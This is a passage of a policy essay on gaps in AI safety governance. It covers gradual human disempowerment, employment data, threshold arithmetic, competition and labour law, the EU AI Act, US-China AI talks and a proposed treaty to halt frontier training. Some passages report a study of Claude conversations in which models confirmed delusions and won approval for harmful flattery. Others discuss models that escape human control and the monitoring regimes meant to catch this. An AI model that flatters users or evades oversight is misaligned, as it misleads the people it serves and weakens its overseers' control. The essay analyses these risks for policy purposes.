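Critics most often complain that the argument lacks concrete scenarios and evidence. Kulveit and colleagues offer mechanisms and historical comparisons, but no dated scenario in which each step is plausible and no probability of their own. The most specific numbers they quote come from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result. This is a personal estimate in an online post and deserves little weight. A slow change in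 whole societies will not produce clear proof until late, but that reasoning would also excuse the lack of evidence for a wrong theory, so early measurements matter.

If AI is making people less necessary, employment data should eventually reflect this. Bengio and colleagues report that national studies in Denmark and the United States found no clear relationship between AI and total employment. The effects so far are limited to certain jobs, workers and firms. Four months after the release of ChatGPT, writing jobs on one online labour platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. In the United States, employment in jobs exposed to AI has fallen for younger workers but held steady or risen for older ones. British firms that are highly exposed to AI have slowed their hiring, especially of junior staff.

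These results fit an early stage of the scenario, but they also fit an ordinary adjustment to new technology, in which some workers lose out and demand grows elsewhere. For example, demand for freelance machine learning programmers rose by 24% after ChatGPT appeared. The results therefore do not support the claim that the economy already needs people less.

### Evidence from conversations and experiments

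Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied whether 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude models could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three risks. No researcher read the conversations without permission.

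Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the model confirmed a delusion or invented information, made up 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Signs that harm had occurred were rarer, at 0.048% of conversations for distorted beliefs and 0.018% for actions that users appeared to regret. Some of these users had sent messages written by the model and later said "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

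Two further results suggest that AI companies might not correct the problem by themselves. Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received more approval than average. A company that trains its models to please users in the moment could therefore make the models worse advisers on decisions where independent judgement matters. Conversations with this potential for harm also appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although this may be because different users gave ratings.

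One limit of the study is that a Claude model judged other Claude models. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Sharma and colleagues also measured harm to a person within one situation, which they distinguish from the structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They suggest the two are linked because teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone while their output reflects the users' values less and less, but the study did not test this. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud co-wrote both the study and *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the study is not an independent check on the theory.

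Studies of skill and attention give more direct evidence about one possible safeguard, having a human check the AI. Bengio and colleagues describe a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support began. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who labelled data with AI help, participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. Under a rule that keeps a human in charge, that person may therefore approve the AI's decisions without properly judging them.

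None of this measures whether people across society are losing influence to AI. A person could keep all their skills, hold accurate beliefs and act on their own values, and still have little influence because no employer or government needed them.

### What the documents offer

The International AI Safety Report 2026 has a section on labour markets and another on human autonomy. For labour markets, Bengio and colleagues mention slower deployment, AI that creates new tasks for workers, and better data on how AI affects jobs and wages. Retraining is a popular proposal but has had mixed results. They describe the main problem for governments as supporting workers without stalling productivity growth, which treats a lost job mainly as a loss of income. A country that fully compensated its displaced workers would succeed by that standard, even though it might be a clear case of relative disempowerment.

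The mitigations for risks to human autonomy focus on individuals. Organisations could hold people more accountable for decisions, vary their tasks to keep them attentive, or run "reliance drills" to find out whether staff depend too heavily on AI. Schools could teach pupils to use AI well. Bengio and colleagues note that making people work without AI gives up some of its benefits and goes against what users want.

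Bengio and colleagues list the society-wide version among the evidence gaps. They report that losses of individual autonomy could accumulate across economic, political and social systems until they cross a threshold, but call such possibilities "highly speculative" and say methods to detect them are lacking. The passage scores 1 for coverage, or 2 if the scorer treats a gap in the evidence as a call for research.

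The Singapore agendas score 2. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) had a heading for "downstream impact assessment and forecasting", and Casper and Mindermann kept the subject in 2026, adding risk analysis and prediction. This research is not a measure, because the agenda does not require any ministry or company to act on the findings. A strict scorer could give a 1, because researchers can study inequality or misinformation without examining whether people are losing influence. Casper and Mindermann drew their proposals partly from the International AI Safety Report, so their agenda and that report are not independent evidence of concern.

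The other families offer very little against this threat. The Paris summit statement lists the future of work among its priorities, which a generous scorer might count as a 1. The Beijing red line against AI systems that seek power does not apply, because in this scenario humans can lose influence without any system seeking power. A score of 3 would need a sentence such as "Governments should publish the share of public revenue that comes from taxes on work each year, and limit further automation of public offices if it falls below half."

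### Twenty small deployments

Suppose a government reviews any AI deployment that would move 10% or more of the remaining human decisions in an economy to AI. Twenty deployments follow, and each moves 3%. None comes near the line, so nobody reviews any of them. The share of decisions that people still make is then

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54,

so about 46% of decisions have moved. Three more deployments would take the share past half.

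Lowering the threshold changes little, because companies can take smaller steps. With a threshold of 2%, forty deployments that each moved 1.5% of the remaining decisions would also escape review, and together they would move about 45% of all decisions. Each step also moves a smaller share of the original total than the one before. In the original example, the first deployment moves 3% of all decisions, but the twentieth moves only 1.7%, because there are fewer left to move. Real deployments overlap and are much harder to count, and some create new decisions for people, so the calculation illustrates a flaw in the rule and is not a forecast.

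Gradual loss of human influence fails, to some degree, all five conditions for a workable threshold. There is no single object to which a threshold could apply, since each deployment can be harmless and the harm comes from their combined effect. An advance indicator may exist for jobs, but hardly yet for culture or politics. Nobody has defined where the threshold should lie, and Kulveit and colleagues list the search for tipping points among the open research questions. A government that saves money by replacing officials with AI and collects tax on AI profits is not an independent gatekeeper. Holding back one deployment has almost no effect, because the others go ahead.

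### Thresholds for a whole society

The obvious repair is to measure the total. If the line were at 30% of all decisions, the twelfth deployment would cross it. This solves the problem of the missing object, at least on paper, and raises the question of what to count. Kulveit and colleagues propose the first five indicators below, and the sixth follows from their comparison with rentier states:

| Indicator | How it could mislead |
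|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | May stay high while staff merely approve what AI proposes |
| AI's share of GDP | Needs a new accounting category that separates AI from other software and machines |
| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | A manager's signature can make an AI decision look human |
| Share of popular content made mainly by people | Creators may hide their use of AI |
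| Complexity of legislation | Laws can become complicated for reasons unrelated to AI |
| Share of public revenue from taxes on work | Also changes whenever a government reforms its taxes |

Wages, which governments already watch closely, may be among the worst indicators of declining human influence. Kulveit and colleagues reproduce a simplified model in which wages rise during the first period of automation and collapse shortly before AI can do everything. A government that waited for wages to fall would be reassured until very late. Several indicators together would be harder to misread, but politicians could more easily cite whichever one looked best.

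Delay makes any of them less useful. Suppose companies make five deployments a year and the statistics appear a year late. By the time officials learn that the twelfth deployment crossed the 30% line, companies have made seventeen, and about 40% of decisions have moved to AI.

A statistical office could publish the figure independently, but only a legislature or a regulator with legal powers could act on it. Stopping only the twelfth company would be unfair, because it did no more than the other eleven, and undoing what all twelve did might be impossible if the people who once did the work have retired or lost their skills.

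A response need not single out any one company, however. A central bank raises interest rates for everyone when inflation is too high, without identifying which businesses raised prices first. Similarly, a legislature could adopt a tax on AI revenue that rises automatically as an indicator worsens. Suppose the tax takes effect after the twelfth deployment and leads companies to move 2% of the remaining decisions to AI at each deployment instead of 3%. After twenty deployments, about 41% of decisions have moved instead of 46%. The tax slows the change but does not stop it, and a tax high enough to stop it would remove much of the benefit that led companies to adopt AI.

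A government can hold back a change that many actors chose separately, but only within its own borders. If a few countries give up the economic gains from AI to protect human influence, the strongest economies may end up being those where people have the least influence. A threshold for a whole society would work best as an agreement among the main AI powers, but they would have to agree on what to measure and where to set the threshold, which is much harder than agreeing that a model has broken into a browser.

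### Other measures

Legislatures could require a human decision in certain matters, such as court judgments. The scope of this rule is easy to define, and an appeal court could enforce it independently. Its weakness is that people tend to approve whatever a machine suggests. To counter this, judges would need time to think and would have to decide some cases without AI to keep their skills, which would reduce the savings that made AI attractive. A ban on AI systems owning assets or trading in certain markets is also fairly easy to define, but it achieves little if the legal owners follow an AI's advice on every purchase.

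Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies gain more by evading a limit when complying means giving up more value. They still see stopgaps as useful steps towards more lasting solutions. The calculation supports this view, since at five deployments a year, a rule that halved the pace would add years in which voters and workers still had the power to demand something better.

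Using tax revenue to pay people to participate in important sectors would give them some influence as well as an income. A paid juror, teacher or local inspector can refuse, object or report what happens, while a citizen who only receives a payment has no influence over the payer. But if the state pays people for tasks it doesn't need, they depend on the state as much as before.

Employers and schools could start reliance drills and lessons in using AI now. These measures protect people's judgement but not their bargaining power. Faster and more representative democratic procedures would address political influence more directly, and so would a requirement that people be able to understand the laws AI helps to draft. AI delegates could help citizens follow thousands of decisions they have no time to read about, but a citizen who stops checking the delegate has handed over one more decision.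 Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody, themselves included, yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

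## Whether other laws and proposals fill the gaps

Other laws and institutions can protect against threats that the AI safety documents leave out. A government could tax AI revenue through its finance ministry, or reserve certain decisions for people through its courts, without an AI safety document. Hung and colleagues found that finance and healthcare get relatively little attention in AI-specific federal texts, although experts rate both sectors as highly vulnerable. But banks and hospitals are already subject to long-standing rules that are not about AI.

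### Checking whether another law applies

A reader can test the assumption that some law covers a danger by naming the law, the actor it binds, the conduct it covers, and a case where someone has used it or could use it.

Criminal law already deals with coups, but only those that fail. The law against insurrection binds everyone in the country and covers attempts to overthrow the constitutional order. South Korean prosecutors used it in January 2025 to charge President Yoon Suk Yeol over his brief declaration of martial law. Parliament had voted down martial law within hours, partly because soldiers sent there held back. If obedient machines had taken their place, the prosecutors might never have had the chance to bring a case.

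### Competition law

Competition law is the obvious candidate to cover collusion among AI agents and the slow concentration of economic power. The EU's founding treaties ban the abuse of a dominant position and agreements that restrict competition, and the American Sherman Act has similar bans. These laws are in force and bind companies whether or not they use AI.

Authorities have already applied competition law to pricing software. In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, which makes software that recommends rents, alleging that landlords used it to share confidential data. RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025. The case depended on competitors passing data to a common supplier. If pricing programs learn to follow one another's public prices without such sharing, there may be no agreement to prosecute, because courts in Europe and America generally let a firm adapt to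 what its competitors visibly do. The German petrol stations whose margins rose after they adopted such software probably broke no law unless there was some contact between them.

An American court has also applied competition law to Google, a leading AI developer. It ruled in August 2024 that the company had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, and in September 2025 it barred exclusive distribution deals for Google's Gemini AI app as well as for its search engine. But this remedy came almost five years after the lawsuit was filed. Britain's competition authority took 15 months to decide, in March 2025, that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not count as a merger. A company that becomes dominant simply by building better models breaks neither American nor European competition law, and competition law does not cover a government that uses AI to entrench itself.

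### Labour and social policy

An EU directive from 1998 requires employers that plan mass dismissals to consult workers' representatives and notify a public authority. It is in force and applies even if an AI system replaces the workers. In countries that count dismissals over 90 days, the duty begins at 20 dismissals. A company could therefore dismiss 19 people in every 90-day period, or about 76 a year, without having to consult anyone. The directive also doesn't apply if a company only stops hiring junior staff.

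Some newer rules protect human decisions directly. The EU's Platform Work Directive requires a person to make any decision to suspend or dismiss someone who works through a digital platform, such as a delivery rider. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law. EU data protection law also limits fully automated decisions about people. In December 2023 the EU's highest court held that an automated credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. That ruling addresses cases where a person approves whatever the machine suggests, but it protects one applicant at a time and does not limit how many decisions a society hands to AI.

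Unemployment benefits and pensions bind the state but replace only income, so as measures against gradual disempowerment they fail the check on conduct.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. As a treaty, it can create legal duties that the summit declarations cannot. However, it takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three by Council members, and then binds only the states that have ratified it. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day, but signing does not oblige them to carry it out. Readers can check the Council's list of ratifications to see whether a particular country has ratified it.

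The convention comes closer to covering the power concentration scenario than any of the consensus documents. It requires parties to take measures to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of the courts. For example, a court in a ratifying state could cite this duty against a law that let the executive's AI system decide which judges hear political cases.

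The convention's exceptions weaken it where a coup is most likely to begin. It doesn't cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Each state also chooses whether to apply it to private companies or address their risks in other ways. A conference of the parties oversees the convention, but no court enforces it.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

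The EU AI Act places binding duties on developers of the strongest general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Since August 2025, developers that put such a model on the EU market have had to assess and reduce its systemic risks, but they have until August 2027 for models already on the market by then. The Act's timetable allows the European Commission to fine developers from 2 August 2026.

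A code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. Companies may refuse to sign it, but the Act binds them anyway. Signatories must assess four systemic risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control over an AI system.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared definitions of loss of control. The code does not require the loss to be irreversible, while the International AI Safety Report requires that humans have no clear path to regaining control. Both definitions require an AI system to escape human control, but in gradual disempowerment the systems can keep doing what their owners want. Stix and colleagues left disempowerment out of their classification because it was too uncertain.

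The EU AI Act is most useful for open-weight models. Its exemptions for open-source developers do not apply to models with systemic risk, so if Moonshot's Kimi K3 passed the training compute threshold, Moonshot has the same core duties in Europe as OpenAI. The Commission could demand Moonshot's risk assessment and order it to withdraw the model, though people who had already downloaded the model would still have their copies. Signatories to the Act's code of practice must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to society as a whole. A developer could add power concentration to its list, but it would be choosing to investigate itself. The Act doesn't apply to AI built purely for military use.

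California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, also includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers have to report, as Stix and colleagues note. The law protects certain employees who warn about catastrophic risks, which the shared measures do not. But it defines catastrophic risk in terms of mass casualties or at least a billion dollars in damage from weapons, autonomous crimes or a model that evades control, so it might not protect an engineer who warned that executives were using an obedient model to plan a coup.

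### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025 a UN General Assembly resolution created a scientific panel of 40 experts and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Neither can bind a state or a company. The resolution limits both to non-military subjects, and the panel's annual report has to be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

They therefore fail the check for every scenario if passing requires specifying who must do what. The panel could still help with gradual disempowerment by agreeing on how to measure it. For example, if 40 experts from different regions recommended a common way to calculate how much public revenue comes from taxes on work, statistical offices could adopt it.

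### The White House accord and the pacing letter

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the American administration's preferred term for AI. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists four layers of control. Companies are to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the whole arrangement.

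The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A company that publicly claimed to follow the accord but ignored it might still break consumer law, since the US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims.

The accord's outside auditor and independent board committee are among the few checks that could keep a company's own executives from concentrating power, but the controls to be audited concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems unintentionally. An executive who deliberately used a well-behaved model for political ends would not trigger any of these controls. There is also no common auditor or testing method, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*, and a company that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one.

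The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" has even less legal weight, because it binds neither its signatories nor those it addresses. Competition law could also prevent companies from slowing down together, since an agreement among rivals to delay their products can be an illegal restriction of supply, even if the motive is safety. A government could remove that obstacle by ordering the delay itself or passing an exemption.

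### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

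Of all these instruments, the channel comes closest to the problem of accidental escalation. In the repeated escalation game, a 2% rate of mistakes per agent led to permanent conflict within 20 rounds about 55% of the time. Suppose a phone call clears up four out of five mistakes before the other side reacts. Each agent's rate of harmful mistakes falls to 0.4%, and the chance of conflict becomes

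1 − 0.996⁴⁰ ≈ 15%.

The benefit depends on trust, because a government that attacked on purpose could also call and say the attack was an accident. The other side therefore needs some way to test the explanation.

Much of the channel is still undefined. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who will answer the call. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says each government first needs a domestic rule requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise a government could learn about an accident from the country it affected. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, calls for deadlines, a list of the information to share, and consequences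 for failing to report.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that they agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement names two actors and covers the conduct that worries people most about military AI. But "involved" could mean anything from planning an attack to pressing a button after the machine has chosen the target, and without inspections neither side can check whether the other complies. Officials scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, as the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reports in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

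### A treaty to halt frontier development

Some researchers want states to go much further. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation, and think that AI far smarter than people could cause human extinction. Their treaty would:

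- ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP;
- require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP;
- locate existing AI chips, track new ones and put any large group of them under inspection;
- restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify;
- punish violations, beginning with diplomacy and economic sanctions.

The proposed training limit is strict, at one fifth of the roughly 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Nobody could keep more computing power together outside monitored facilities than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, 16 of them would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. A small hidden group could therefore train a model that should have been monitored, but would struggle to train a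 banned one.

Better algorithms would erode this protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a legal run just below 10²⁴ operations in four years' time would achieve as much as a run of about 8 × 10²⁵ today, because 3⁴ = 81. They would therefore restrict research as well as chips, though they admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. To verify compliance, they would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

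Which countries join a halt matters just as much. By one estimate, if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

A halt would affect the four scenarios unevenly, because existing models would stay in use:

| Scenario | What a halt would delay | What would continue |
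|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | The training of stronger models that someone could publish | Misuse of weights already in circulation |
| Multi-agent risk | More capable agents | Collusion and escalation among today's agents |
| Power concentration | Sole control of a superintelligence | Surveillance, propaganda and coup plots that use current models |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI that can do nearly all human work | Replacement of people by current models as firms adopt them |

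The halt would do the most to delay the extreme version of power concentration. Scher and colleagues expect that, without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, even if its developer managed to align it. The halt would do the least to delay gradual disempowerment in the short run, because companies can spend years finding new uses for existing models. Scher and colleagues list unemployment and power concentration among the problems governments should work on during the halt, so they do not present the halt as a solution to either.

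A halt would also create a risk of abuse by governments, because inspectors would have powers to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept this but argue that unrestricted development carries a much greater risk of authoritarian rule. Their comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is fairly near and its owners could control it. Someone who doubts either point would see a definite increase in state surveillance to guard against a remote danger. The halt would also give up medical and scientific benefits from better general models, although the treaty would allow specialised AI such as self-driving cars.

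The consensus documents have not adopted a halt, for fairly clear reasons. Many signatories are companies that would lose their main business if they halted, or governments that hope to lead in AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit on 19 November, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The Straits Times reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Scher and colleagues agree that political will is missing and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building. The incident channel could be such a step, even if neither government intends it as one.

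### The case for a narrow agreement

Defenders can argue that the consensus documents are narrow for good reason. Rivals could agree at Bletchley because the subject was limited to frontier models. Two major Bletchley signatories did not sign the broader Paris statement, and the equally broad New Delhi declaration required little of anyone. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be near the most that relations between the two countries allow. On the defenders' view, safety negotiators should secure what they can and leave markets to competition authorities, jobs to labour ministries, and coups to constitutions and courts.

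This defence has merit because competition authorities can impose remedies on Google, which no summit could do, and scientists at a safety conference have no mandate to redesign the tax system. A document that demanded all of this would probably have vaguer wording or fewer signatures.

But the other bodies have not divided the work as the defence assumes. The newest AI-specific instruments, including the EU's code of practice, California's law and the White House accord, mostly cover the same dangers as the consensus documents: weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control. Older laws cover more of what happens in markets and workplaces, but they work slowly or apply only after a particular event, such as an agreement between competitors or a mass dismissal. And the Council of Europe's convention, the EU AI Act and the UN bodies all leave out military AI. Each exclusion is understandable,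 since states guard their armies closely, but together they mean that limits on military AI depend heavily on the American and Chinese leaders' agreement on human involvement.

There is also nobody responsible for making sure that other bodies deal with the dangers the documents leave out. A competition authority may not know that safety negotiators are relying on it to deal with collusion among AI agents, and it may lack the staff to test for it. The documents could fix this without becoming much broader by naming the body expected to deal with each omitted danger and requesting a public reply within a year. If a competition authority replied that it had no power over programs that learn to raise prices together, legislators would at least know which law to change.
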